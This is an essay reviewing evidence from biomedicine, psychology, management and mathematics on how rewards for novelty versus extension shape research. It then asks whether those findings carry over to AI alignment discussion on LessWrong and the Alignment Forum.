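Some evidence comes from real funding decisions. Wang recounts that extra money from the 2009 US stimulus law let the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cutoff. Per dollar, their citation impact was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had met it. At ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, programme directors choose projects themselves and tend to favour proposals that divide reviewers. The projects they chose did not perform significantly worse in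 the short term. Both cases suggest that a funder can depart from its reviewers' ranking without losing much, though neither tests a golden ticket.

### Making earlier work easier to use

Scientists who want to build on a study often need its materials. In biology these may be living cells, which a laboratory can lose, contaminate or refuse to share. Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that a vigorous cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of other cell lines widely used in the 1970s, casting doubt on decades of cancer research. Every biologist benefits from reliable cells, but an individual scientist gains little by checking and distributing them.

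In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2010; final version published 2011), Furman and Stern studied whether depositing a biological material in the American Type Culture Collection led more scientists to build on the article that first described it. The collection is a large US library that tests the materials it receives, preserves them and supplies them to other researchers.

Important materials are more likely to end up in such a library, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Furman and Stern therefore used three collections that moved there for reasons unrelated to the materials' importance. Two moved in the early 1980s because of funding pressures at the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering, and the third moved after its head left the National Cancer Institute in 1994. They linked the materials to 108 articles, paired each article with a similar one from the same journal, and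 compared citations before and after the transfer.

After the transfer, annual citations rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the method. The main estimate was 125%, but it fell to 68% when Furman and Stern allowed the deposited articles a different long-term trend from the others. The gain grew from about 40% soon after the transfer to over 125% ten years later.

Two findings make it more likely that the library increased the use of earlier work, rather than only shifting citations from one article about a material to another. Related articles by the same authors also gained citations after the transfer, and the number of institutions citing a deposited article for the first time rose by 98%.

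The main weakness is that 102 of the 108 articles come from the two collections that moved in the early 1980s, so a surge of interest in tumour cells at that time could be mistaken for an effect of the library. Comparison with the paired articles should account for a surge across the whole subject, but not one limited to these particular cells, so the lower estimate of 68% is safer.

Furman and Stern roughly estimate that depositing a material costs at most about $10,000 and would bring an article 10 to 41 extra citations over five years. That is $240 to $1,030 per extra citation, compared with about $2,900 per citation for new research at a leading biology department. This favours spending more on libraries of such materials, but the comparison applies only to articles with a material worth sharing.

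The extra citations came mainly from papers that covered more than one subject. Citations from these papers rose by more than 150%, while those from single-subject papers fell slightly. If this split roughly reflects how scientists used the materials, the library may have encouraged new applications more than close follow-up work. A biologist could use a deposited cell line for years without retesting the original claim about it.

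### Sharing partial solutions

Researchers can also choose when to share their work. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) expected early sharing to help people build on each other's work, but also to weaken their incentive to contribute and lead them to try fewer approaches. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, they tested this with a two-week programming contest on the website TopCoder, where 733 people signed up to improve an algorithm for a genomics problem from Harvard Medical School.

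Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by skill and randomly split each successive set of three among three separate groups, one to each group. In the first group, everyone could see and reuse each partial solution as soon as someone submitted it. In the second, solutions stayed hidden until the end. The third group could share only in the second week. Prizes depended on how a solution ranked within its own group.

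In a contest studied by Boudreau and Lakhani, more people took part when solutions stayed hidden, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes trials of innovation policy. They worked harder and tried a greater variety of approaches, but spent much of their effort on weak ones. When solutions were shared immediately, the Lab reports, participants tried fewer approaches, and performance rose smoothly until many solutions clustered near the best one. Boudreau and Lakhani found that sharing produced better solutions at lower cost in this contest, but they caution against assuming it always would.

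This trial assigned participants at random, but it had only one group for each rule. Everyone in the sharing group could see the same solutions, so one strong entry in the first few days could have shaped what the others did. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of three contests than of 733 independent people. Boudreau and Lakhani say that the third group's results support the main comparison, which eases this concern a little.

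The best time to share work probably depends on the problem. Innovation Growth Lab suggests that sharing early is more useful when people already know an effective solution, and that keeping work hidden until the end may be better when they don't. This seems plausible, but one contest on one problem cannot establish it.

### What nobody has tried to reward

Efforts to encourage exploration have changed what scientists stand to gain or lose. HHMI gave its investigators security if a bold project failed, and the Villum Experiment funded people with unorthodox ideas. The library and the programming contest made it easier to build on existing work, but neither offered a job, a long grant or a guaranteed publication for doing so. These two cases show that people reuse more when reuse is easy, but not whether more scientists would develop, test or correct earlier claims if their careers depended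 on it.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Azoulay and colleagues followed the explorers and counted their successes and failures. Furman and Stern counted citations to the original articles, which reward the scientist who made the material but don't measure what happened to the careers of those who used it. A comparable test of extension would give some scientists secure appointments to check and develop other people's results, and follow them alongside similar colleagues. It would have to count the false claims they corrected as well as their citations.

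## What happens in fields that reward new theories?

Most of the evidence on scientific rewards comes from biomedicine, where a new idea usually comes with an experiment that others can repeat. Much conceptual work on AI alignment has no such experiment, so fields that work mainly with concepts and arguments are a closer comparison. Researchers in psychology, management and mathematics have long disputed whether their fields reward new ideas too generously.

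### Measures that few people reuse

Psychologists cannot directly observe qualities such as self-esteem or job satisfaction, so they define the quality, which they call a construct, and then write a questionnaire or design a task to measure it. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) complain in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes and avoid using anyone else's.

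Their evidence comes from two American Psychological Association databases. PsycTests catalogues individual tests, and PsycInfo records which tests each study used. According to these records, psychologists have used most measures only once or twice. Seven measures have more than 10,000 recorded uses each. Five of these measure depression, alone or together with anxiety, so even the most widely used measures often serve the same purpose.

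Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *A Fragmented Field*, combined two of the association's databases covering 30 years. They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year, and that the field is becoming more fragmented. The study's online supplement measures fragmentation with the Hill-Shannon diversity index:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is one measure's share of all recorded uses, and D is the number of equally popular measures that would give the same spread. If psychologists used four measures equally often, D would be 4. If one of the four accounted for 97% of uses and the others for 1% each, D would be about 1.2.

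| Subfield | D |
|---|---|
| Personality and social psychology | 919 |
| Work psychology | 671 |
| Health and clinical psychology | 499 |
| Educational and developmental psychology | 429 |
| Cognitive psychology | 132 |

Work psychology ranks second here, but *Read My Lips* (Bowling, Sessa and colleagues, 2025) says it has been the most fragmented of these five subfields for over 20 years. The ranking depends on the index used, and D does not adjust for a subfield's size or range of topics.

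These figures also don't show how many measures are redundant. A subfield that studies more topics needs more measures, and other researchers have had little time to adopt many of the new ones. But if psychologists were gradually settling on the best measures, the field should be getting less fragmented.

### One idea under several names

The name of a psychological measure is a poor guide to its content. The PsycTests database lists 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that measures with the same name measure the same thing, and the jangle fallacy to assume that measures with different names measure different things.

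The jangle fallacy may be common in research on couples. *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (2026) found that a single general factor captured most of the variance in 34 common measures of relationships.

Random error makes such duplicates hard to spot. A scale's reliability, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from random error. Unreliable scales weaken the correlation that researchers observe:

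observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

If two scales measure the same construct and each has a reliability of 0.7, the true correlation is 1 but the observed correlation is 0.7. A researcher who ignores measurement error may conclude that the scales measure related but distinct constructs. Bowling and colleagues think that redundant constructs usually become established through weak studies of this kind, because few studies correct for every source of error.

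Researchers can also mistake different concepts for the same one. People who fill in several questionnaires at one sitting may answer them all in the same mood, which raises the correlations between them. A happy spouse might give high marks on all 34 relationship measures even if trust and passion are different things. A strong general factor therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the measures are redundant.

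### Why psychologists keep adding constructs

Bowling and colleagues report that the number of constructs in work psychology has more than doubled since 2013, and they partly blame the incentive to collect citations. A paper that introduces a construct may receive hundreds or thousands of citations, which help the author win promotion and raise the journal's impact factor. However, their examples are famous successes, and most new measures are little used, so the typical inventor probably gains much less.

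Constructs and measures also multiply for reasons other than this reward. Around 2000, separate teams introduced "abusive supervision", "workplace incivility" and "social undermining", perhaps without knowing of each other's work. Sociologists, political scientists and psychologists all study social class, and one review found at least 14 constructs under that heading. Elson and colleagues mention that some researchers promote their own brands, but also that it is hard to find a reusable measure in such a large literature. According to *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* (2026), poor reporting makes existing measures harder to reuse.

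Almost all the widely used psychological tests come from clinical psychology, even though clinical psychologists also have careers to build. A likely reason is that clinicians need to compare a patient's score with other patients' scores, which they can do only if others have used the same test. The reward for novelty probably adds to the proliferation of tests, but it does not explain why clinicians share tests more than other psychologists do.

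### When many measures lead to agreement

Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024), in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, reply that having many measures can be healthy. A questionnaire may need new wording for another language or age group, and rival theories of psychopathy need different measures. Few constructs, if any, have as many measures as general mental ability. These tests give largely consistent results, which is good evidence that they measure the same thing, and a single test could not have provided that evidence.

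This supports comparing measures more than inventing them. The tests of mental ability are informative because psychologists have checked them against each other. A measure that its author used once and nobody compared with any other adds no such evidence.

Personality researchers also turned an excess of constructs into something useful. Over several decades they proposed "will to achieve", "dependability", "prudence", "self-control" and other traits. Later researchers combined these into conscientiousness, one of five traits in a model of personality that is now among the most widely accepted. In 1991 Barrick and Mount found that conscientious people performed better in all the jobs they examined, which helped persuade work psychologists to adopt the model.

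Researchers who study workplace aggression have not merged their overlapping constructs in this way. Questions about social isolation appear in measures of abusive supervision, bullying, incivility, ostracism and social undermining. Bullying, incivility and interpersonal conflict also have similar correlations with job satisfaction and well-being. Reviewers pointed out the overlap in 2011 and 2015. Psychologists could examine it with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people answer in similar ways, but Bowling and colleagues say psychologists have done little about the overlap. They suspect that researchers get too little credit for merging constructs and risk offending colleagues who are attached to the existing ones.

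That is plausible, but personality researchers presumably faced similar incentives. One difference may be that the five-factor model gave its proponents a new theory to be known for, whereas a paper showing that two aggression scales overlap only removes a distinction. If so, researchers can be rewarded for novelty when they consolidate old ideas, as long as they present the result as a new framework.

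The proposed remedies would make new constructs harder to introduce. Elson and colleagues want journals to reject studies that use a new measure without supporting evidence from independent data. Bowling and colleagues call for a temporary halt to new constructs in work psychology. Iliescu and colleagues warn, however, that too much standardisation could hamper replication, because one way to check a finding is to measure the same construct differently.

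### The theory requirement in management

Many management journals require every paper to make a strong theoretical contribution. In 2007 the management scholar Donald Hambrick argued that this requirement discourages researchers from testing existing theories and from simply describing facts.

Suppose a researcher discovers that firms run by their founders close fewer factories. This may be worth knowing, but to publish it the researcher has to supply a theory, and the easiest one to write is an explanation that fits the data already collected. Anyone who later tests that explanation also needs a theoretical contribution to publish the result. If there are 100 untested theories, and every new paper tests one and proposes another, there will still be 100 untested theories however many papers appear.

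In work psychology, Bowling and colleagues say that journals expect even replications to contribute to theory. They add that once a journal has published a new construct, it is unlikely to publish a later paper showing that the construct is redundant, which makes unnecessary constructs hard to remove.

The requirement has a sensible purpose, which is to keep isolated findings from piling up without anyone asking what they mean. *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* retells Forscher's parable from some sixty years ago, in which scientists are like brickmakers who became so absorbed in making bricks that they forgot about the buildings. But readers can also learn what a finding means from a decisive test of an old theory, so this purpose doesn't justify asking for a new theory every time. The requirement's effect depends largely on whether editors accept such a test as a theoretical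 contribution.

*I've Got a Theory Paper—Do You?*, a reply to Hambrick, argues that part of the problem comes from people misunderstanding and misusing the word "theory". If authors and editors call any set of hypotheses a theory, journals can enforce their rule and still publish little real theory.

The theory requirement could cause proliferation more directly than citations do, because it determines what gets published. But there is little evidence that it causes proliferation. Hambrick pointed out that the word "theory" is more common in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, a leading management journal, than in the *Journal of Finance*. That could reflect what the journals require, but finance researchers may just agree on more of their theory and have less need to mention it. A better comparison would be the share of each field's published theories that later researchers test.

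Other causes probably contribute too. *Beyond redundancy* (2026) notes that overlapping constructs keep appearing in organisational research even where measurement is sophisticated and attributes this partly to the gap between academics and practitioners.

### Credit for unproved theorems

Mathematicians have a stricter test for new ideas, because they expect a proof. But they sometimes give a respected colleague credit for a theorem before anyone has seen a complete proof. Jaffe and Quinn warned in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993) that this can stop others from finishing the work.

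Jaffe and Quinn base their argument on mathematicians' custom of not giving credit twice for the same result. Verifying another mathematician's conjecture is a respected achievement, but filling in the details of their theorem is a chore. If someone announces a theorem with only a sketch of a proof and receives full credit, others have little reason to complete it. They can't safely build on it either, because they don't know which parts are reliable. Jaffe and Quinn say this creates a "dead area". The missing proof often comes much later, from people working on a separate topic for which they can claim credit.

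Jaffe had experienced something like this. In 1973, while he was trying to prove that phase transitions occur in quantum field theory, Dobrushin and Minlos announced that they had proved it. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Glimm, Jaffe and Spencer resumed their own work and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

Another example is the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which collapsed after a generation of brilliant but loosely argued work. Henri Poincaré's intuitive paper of 1895 founded much of modern topology, but Jaffe and Quinn say the subject then took 15 or 20 years to develop because he had "claimed too much, proved too little". They also criticise William Thurston for announcing a "geometrization theorem" about a large class of three-dimensional spaces but never fully publishing the proof. By contrast, André Weil presented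 his ideas about an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis as conjectures, and mathematicians celebrated the people who proved them.

Jaffe and Quinn wanted to encourage speculation but keep it separate from proof. They proposed these rules:

- Authors should either give complete proofs or say that their work is incomplete. In incomplete work they should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show".
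- The title and abstract of a speculative paper should ideally say that it is speculative.
- The mathematician who proves a result should receive a major share of the credit.
- Journals should publish research announcements only as summaries of full papers that they have already accepted.

### Do others finish the work anyway?

Several mathematicians and physicists published replies in 1994, and some described cases in which others did finish the work. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, recalled that William Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty and that better analysts supplied correct proofs, even though Hodge kept the glory. Saunders Mac Lane wrote that Zariski and Grothendieck, who helped make Italian geometry rigorous, now clearly outrank all the Italians. The physicist Daniel Friedan thought that a rigorous proof already earns substantial credit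 if it is difficult or original, or if it disproves the claim.

These cases show that researchers can be rewarded for finishing someone else's work, but they include only work that somebody did finish. If everyone had abandoned a theorem, there would be no famous mathematician to mention for completing it. Jaffe and Quinn's examples have the opposite problem, since they include little about sketchy claims that others quickly completed.

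Poincaré is one of their weaker examples. Morris Hirsch argued that Poincaré was as rigorous as he could be by the standards of his day, and that his topology developed slowly because other mathematicians had little use for it yet.

It is also doubtful that the pursuit of credit made these mathematicians careless. René Thom, another of the cautionary examples, agreed that his work had become less rigorous, but said the change came after 1958, when he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He blamed his own natural tendencies and the influence of his colleague Grothendieck, who encouraged him to think rigour unnecessary. He hardly needed more credit by then, though the medal may have made others more tolerant of his sketches.

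The historian Jeremy Gray added that, as far as he knew, all the mathematicians in the examples had done their best to publish correct statements. An author who believes a proof is complete will not label the result a conjecture, so the proposed rules would miss many of the cases that prompted them.

The rules may be too crude even for openly speculative work. Albert Schwarz wanted several labels, because "conjecture" can mean anything from a guess to a nearly complete argument. In 1987 he had conjectured that a quantity in knot theory could come from quantum field theory. A year later Edward Witten gave a detailed but non-rigorous argument for it, and his paper led to hundreds of others. The proposed rules would label both contributions conjectures.

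### How a field can empty

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston argued that mathematicians' real task is to advance human understanding, not mainly to produce theorems. He believed that when Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, people were unhappy more because they wanted to understand why the result was true than because they doubted it. He argued that the emphasis on credit for theorems slows progress, because mathematicians also depend on colleagues who explain, teach and connect ideas.

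Mathematicians left Thurston's first subject, foliations, even though he had published proofs of his most important results in it. Foliations are ways of dividing a space into layers. Thurston worked on them as a graduate student and quickly proved several major theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped studying the subject, although he thought many interesting and approachable questions remained.

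Thurston gives two explanations. His papers assumed so much background that newcomers struggled to learn the proofs. He had also thought that other mathematicians mainly wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject themselves and earn credit for their own theorems.

Thurston worked differently when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He sent notes explaining his way of thinking to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish proofs of theorems he knew how to prove. This left others room to find their own proofs, and by his account the field thrived. He maintained that he had proved the geometrization theorem and that mathematicians had quickly accepted it. He also expected the more general conjecture to need a different kind of proof, and Grigori Perelman provided one in 2002 and 2003.

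*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston gave this account while defending his own work, a context that later writers often forget. Armand Borel, who disliked the proposed rules, still thought that a lack of solid proofs had probably harmed Thurston's programme. Foliations were also fashionable when Thurston arrived, and he says that mathematicians follow fads, so some might have left the field anyway. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) reads the story as evidence that mathematicians choose problems partly for the "contact of minds" they expect to have with an audience.

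If Thurston is right about foliations, clearer labels would not be enough to keep people working in a field. Newcomers may stay away because one person has either claimed the main results without proving them or proved them all. In the second case, newcomers have no missing proofs to supply, so the community would have to give them credit for explaining the results, finding simpler proofs or applying the results elsewhere.

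Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), agreed that mathematicians work as a team and that speculative mathematicians must share credit. But they thought Thurston's informal ways of learning suited people of exceptional ability, while most mathematicians rely on published papers. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as one that experts believed long before they could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that those details were still inconclusive in December 1993. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year, so the experts had been right about the main ideas.

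Mathematicians disagree about how to work, but they largely agree on when a result is finished. Mac Lane recalled that he began with definitions and Atiyah with vague guesses, but both wanted to end with theorems and proofs. Because of this agreement, a known gap in a proof can become an opportunity for other mathematicians. In 1910 Max Dehn published a result about three-dimensional spaces, known as Dehn's lemma, but his proof contained an error. The lemma became an important conjecture, and Papakyriakopoulos proved it in 1957. Psychologists have no equally accepted standard for deciding when two constructs are really one, so a paper showing that workplace incivility and ostracism overlap may start an argument without settling it.

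## Which findings carry over to AI alignment research on forums?

Some participants say that the forums reward new frameworks and neglect extensions of old ones. Explanations from other fields are useful only if this is true, and the evidence is thin. Most of it is participants' impressions, and the few available counts were made to answer other questions.

### Which posts attract links?

LessWrong keeps no running count of links between posts. According to *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, the only figures come from a one-time analysis in late 2023. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* gives the results, including the 100 most linked posts of 2022. It ranks each post by the total karma (score from readers' votes) of the posts that link to it, so a link from a popular post counts for more. The table shows eight of the 100.

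| Post | What it does | Karma | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities | Lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal | 870 | 158 |
| Simulators | Proposes a new way to think about language models | 612 | 127 |
| A central AI alignment problem (the "sharp left turn") | Describes a way alignment could fail | 273 | 96 |
| Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1 | Develops that description | 82 | 8 |
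| The shard theory of human values | Proposes a theory of how values form | 238 | 42 |
| Contra shard theory | Criticises that theory | 101 | 6 |
| Threat Model Literature Review | Reviews earlier work | 73 | 13 |
| But is it really in Rome? | Examines an existing technique for editing models | 102 | 8 |

New frameworks rank highly on the full list, but so do other kinds of post. The top post is a list of arguments. The seventh analyses grokking, a phenomenon other researchers had already reported, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. The ninth criticises other people's alignment plans.

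Two of the follow-ups in the table have obvious originals to compare them with. The post on the sharp left turn got about three times as much karma as the post that refined it, and twelve times as many links. The post on shard theory got more than twice as much karma as the post criticizing it, and seven times as many links.

The gap in links could be a reward for originality, but it would appear in any community that credits its sources, because follow-ups usually link to the original, and so do later authors who only want to mention the idea. The two follow-ups also did well by the site's standards. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports 5,330 posts in 2022, so a place in the top 100 means the top 2%. But the list contains only successes, so it can't show how a typical framework or extension fares.

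The count also includes links from authors to their own posts. In the comments on *2022 and all time posts by pingback count*, one author guessed that all of their own posts would drop off the list without such links. The reply was that popular follow-up work is a useful sign even when authors cite themselves. That is reasonable for measuring a post's importance, but less helpful here, because an author who extends their own framework over a dozen posts may be the only person extending it. Nine of the 100 posts belong to one series, "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety", whose parts probably link to each other.

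### Studies of the alignment literature

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, mapped the field as of early 2022 using 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers. They used a language model to compare the items' titles and abstracts (or opening paragraphs), and an algorithm to sort similar items into five groups. Theoretical work on foundations, values and governance appeared mostly on the forum, and applied work mostly in papers.

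The largest group, with 988 items, covers the conceptual foundations of alignment. Its five most prolific authors wrote 154, 95, 94, 57 and 44 of them, which is at most 45% of the total, and less if they wrote some together. A few people therefore produced much of this work, but they could have been developing separate programmes or constantly building on each other's ideas. Kirchner and colleagues grouped texts by similarity and did not count links between them, and they note that similar texts need not share a method or an agenda.

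Newer studies cover papers rather than forum posts. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be as high as 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent checking cannot be common. But a paper can rarely cite a replication of its own new claim, because other researchers usually attempt to replicate it only after the paper comes out. Counting the later papers that retest each claim would be a fairer measure.

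Alignment researchers who work on reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training, mostly cite recent work. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that 62.2% of the citations in reward-model papers are to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on evaluation metrics. These researchers may be overlooking older ideas, but a researcher who carefully extends last year's method would also cite last year's paper.

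*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studied a network of 4,564 authors linked by co-authorship rather than citations, partly because citations are a noisy sign of influence. Co-authorship doesn't show whether researchers are extending anyone's work. So none of these studies tests whether the forums prefer new frameworks to extensions.

### What participants say

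The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who posts as ricraz, complained in *ricraz's Shortform* that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thinks it mostly reframes how machine-learning researchers already tend to think about neural networks. If he is right, the shard theory post in the table received its 238 karma and 42 links largely for naming a familiar view. Supporters of shard theory might answer that the name made the view easier to discuss and criticise, and at least one critic wrote a widely linked reply.

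*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* says that the field has "nearly no ratchet", meaning no common knowledge of what researchers have abandoned or renamed, or how lines of work relate. That would make earlier work hard to extend, even for people who want to. But a lack of good surveys could explain the missing common knowledge, so it doesn't show that readers prefer new frameworks.

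Others see the opposite problem. A commenter on *PSA*, a post claiming that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, says most people are investing in incremental progress. The commenter thinks machine-learning researchers, policy makers and effective altruists underrate foundational work. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* lists as a problem that newer groups, such as Redwood and Anthropic, take approaches too similar to each other.

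These complaints may all be accurate, because they concern different people. Employees of AI companies and research groups may extend existing methods while independent writers on the forums propose new frameworks. Kirchner and colleagues found that applied work appears mostly in papers and theory mostly on the forum, which fits this explanation.

Some participants also think originality deserves encouragement. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo gives early LessWrong as an example of a productive environment that strongly encouraged unusual thinking. This is consistent with his complaint about shard theory, since a community that encourages unusual ideas can still mistake a new label for a new idea.

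A young field may also produce many frameworks because its researchers have not agreed on one to extend. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this exploration could be a strength.

The premise is therefore plausible but unproven. It is also unclear how much forum rewards affect researchers' careers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that community-building and research reinforce each other in AI safety, and treats web forums and career advice together as one of four core sites. A popular post may well help its author find a job or a grant, but showing this would require following authors over time.

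### What each finding depends on

The findings about established science hold under particular conditions. The table lists the main ones and whether the forums meet them.

| Finding from science | What it depends on | Do the forums meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar projects are the safer way to earn citations | Unfamiliar projects reach publication less often | Mostly not, since authors need no journal's approval |
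| Grant reviewers mark down the most novel plans | Reviewers judge a plan before seeing results | Alignment funders do, but readers of posts mostly don't |
| Review of finished work encourages bold claims | Results can persuade sceptics | Yes for experiments and proofs, seldom for conceptual arguments |
| Highly novel papers gain citations late | Other fields eventually find and cite them | Probably less than for journal papers |
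| Novel papers do better on a conventional base | Editors and readers favour familiar references | No editor requires it, but readers may prefer it |
| Psychologists create overlapping constructs | It is hard to show that two ideas are the same | Yes, for most conceptual posts |

### When every project can be posted

Foster and colleagues judged risky projects a poor bet for citations, because too many of them probably never reach publication. On the forums, an author can post a half-finished idea or a failed attempt. (Kirchner and colleagues describe the Alignment Forum as curated, so this applies more to LessWrong.)

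If every project could be published, the expected reward would be the average number of citations. On the biomedical figures, the expected reward would be 31% higher for new projects than for repeats (11.00 / 8.38) and 54% higher for jumps than for repeats (12.90 / 8.38). These percentages describe articles about chemicals, so they can't predict karma on a forum. Only the direction can carry over: unfamiliar work becomes more attractive when the risk of failing to publish no longer deters people.

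Even the direction of the effect depends on assuming that projects take equally long. In the biomedical example, a jump that took more than 1.54 times as long as a repeat would earn fewer citations per year, even if both were certain to be published. Free posting therefore most favours novelty that is quick to produce, since an author may need a year to work out a strange new idea properly but only a week to rename an old one.

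Authors can also fail by being ignored. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new framework in 20 earns 400 karma, the other 19 earn 10 each, and every extension earns 25. The average framework earns 29.5, slightly more than an extension, but 19 of the 20 authors would have earned more by writing an extension.

How much this matters depends on how often someone posts. In Kirchner and colleagues' data, most researchers had written fewer than five articles, and a few had written more than 60. If each framework has a 5% chance of success, someone who proposes 60 has a 95% chance of at least one success, while someone who proposes four has a 19% chance. Prolific authors can therefore take risks that newcomers can't, unless newcomers have little reputation to lose and don't mind if a post fails.

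### Funders and readers

The penalty for the most novel grant proposals has no direct equivalent for forum posts, because readers vote on finished work. Organisations that fund alignment research may still penalise the most novel proposals. Forum authors depend on this funding, and the charitable Long-Term Future Fund supported two of the people who wrote the 2022 map of the field.

The length of the application could matter. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a review of research on competitive funding, notes that the European Research Council's bias against applicants with very risky records arises mainly at the first stage, when panel members see only a brief project description and the applicant's CV. An alignment funder that decides on a short form is in much the same position, although it may have chosen reviewers for their openness to unusual ideas.

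Funding conditions can also change what scientists attempt. Gross and Bergstrom cite a survey of researchers who received quick grants for work on COVID-19. Asked what they would do with steady, unrestricted funding at their current level, 78% said they would change their research direction "a lot" and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others think unlikely. These are intentions rather than actions, and the respondents weren't alignment researchers. Still, the same alignment researchers could write bold forum posts and cautious grant applications.

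The forums could reduce this caution by letting authors post a first version of an idea before they ask for money, so that funders have some results to judge. Some caution would probably remain. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the NIH renewed risky grants at markedly lower rates than less risky ones, even though reviewers of a renewal can also see earlier results.

Readers also have to decide in advance whether to open a post. Gross's slides on the theory of peer review include this decision, listing "Shall I read this?" and "Shall I cite this?" alongside the decisions of funders and journals. A reader who sees only a title, an author's name and a score has to guess what the post contains, much as a grant panel guesses what a project will find. A truly distant idea from an unknown author may attract few readers, because few can tell from the title why it would matter to them. A catchy new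 term can attract attention before anyone has judged the idea. But a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes, so readers have much less reason for caution than a panel with millions to spend.

### Bold claims without decisive results

Gross and Bergstrom argue that reviewing finished work encourages bold claims. Their argument assumes that everyone agrees on how to interpret the evidence, even if they disagree about the claim. They suggest that this shared approach could be called the scientific paradigm. No such agreement exists for many conceptual posts on alignment forums.

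Suppose again that an author gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, a sceptic gives it 10%, and an experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time. A positive result raises the author's estimate to 86% and the sceptic's to 31%. If the author instead writes a long argument and considers it evidence as strong as the experiment, the author still moves to 86%. But the sceptic thinks a clever person could have written an equally persuasive argument whether the claim was true or false, so the sceptic stays at 10%, and the gap grows from 50 to 76 percentage points.

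Votes on a post whose argument can't be tested mostly show which readers accept the author's way of reasoning. Bold claims may still win many votes, since readers who already lean towards a claim can reward it without waiting for a test. In the original model, the risk of a disappointing result discourages authors from making bold claims they don't believe, but authors don't face that risk when their argument can't fail a test.

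Experiments and proofs on the forums can meet the model's condition. Other researchers can repeat the analysis of grokking and the check on the model-editing technique, and look for mistakes. Conceptual arguments can also persuade sceptics when they expose a contradiction that both sides recognise. The kind of work is therefore likely to matter more than whether it appears on a forum or in a journal.

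Gross and Bergstrom's model does not predict that readers will neglect extensions. They say that scientists can change beliefs by replicating an experiment or combining separate ideas, as well as by proposing something new. If forum readers valued posts only for how much they learned, a good correction of a popular framework should do very well. Neglect of extensions would need another cause, such as credit for being first.

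Counting only posts will also underestimate how much people test and develop each other's ideas, because some corrections appear as comments. A scientist who finds a flaw in a journal article usually has to publish another paper, but a forum reader can explain the problem below the post. However, a comment may earn its author less recognition than an equally useful post.

### Slow recognition and the Annual Review

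Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel journal papers pulled ahead in citations only in the fourth year of their counts. If useful but difficult forum posts follow a similar pattern, their early karma will not reflect how useful they are.

Some posts were linked to more often than their votes would suggest. "Conditioning Generative Models" had only 24 karma but 11 links, while "It's Probably Not Lithium" had 441 karma and 5 links. But three other posts on the list have titles about conditioning generative models, so some of the 11 links may come from sequels. Posts on medical questions, such as the lithium post, may also attract votes from people who never write about the subject. These examples show that votes and links can differ, but they don't show that readers recognise distant ideas late.

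LessWrong's Annual Review looks like a natural test of whether the findings carry over to forums, because members reconsider a year's posts after they have had time to see which ones lasted. In *2019 Review Voting Results*, Ray and habryka list better long-term incentives and rewards among the review's goals. They also praise reviewers who carefully checked posts' claims, so the site gives some recognition for testing other people's work.

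The Review comes too early to be a full test. The results for 2022 came out in February 2024, when the posts were between 13 and 25 months old. In journals, highly novel papers are still behind at that age. Ideas probably spread faster on a forum, where people can reply without waiting for a journal, but nobody has measured how much faster.

A post also needs someone to remember it before the Review can reassess it. Of the 5,330 posts from 2022, 579 received a preliminary vote, and only the 363 with at least two such votes could be reviewed. LessWrong says a post needs a written review to reach the final vote, and 168 posts received at least one and reached it. About 89% of posts received no preliminary vote, and many of those may have been forgotten rather than judged unimportant. The Review can lower the standing of a post that was popular for the wrong reasons much more easily than it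 can raise the standing of one that nobody read.

A better test would be to have members review a random sample of posts after five years, including ones with little karma. They should not see the original scores, because a high score could influence a second judgement as well as a first.

Even five years might not be enough. In the journal study, the long-run advantage of novel papers came entirely from citations in other fields. Researchers in those fields can find a paper through databases, but they may never come across a forum post. If so, a distant idea that forum readers ignore could stay ignored, and good work would be even less certain to be recognised eventually than it is in journals.

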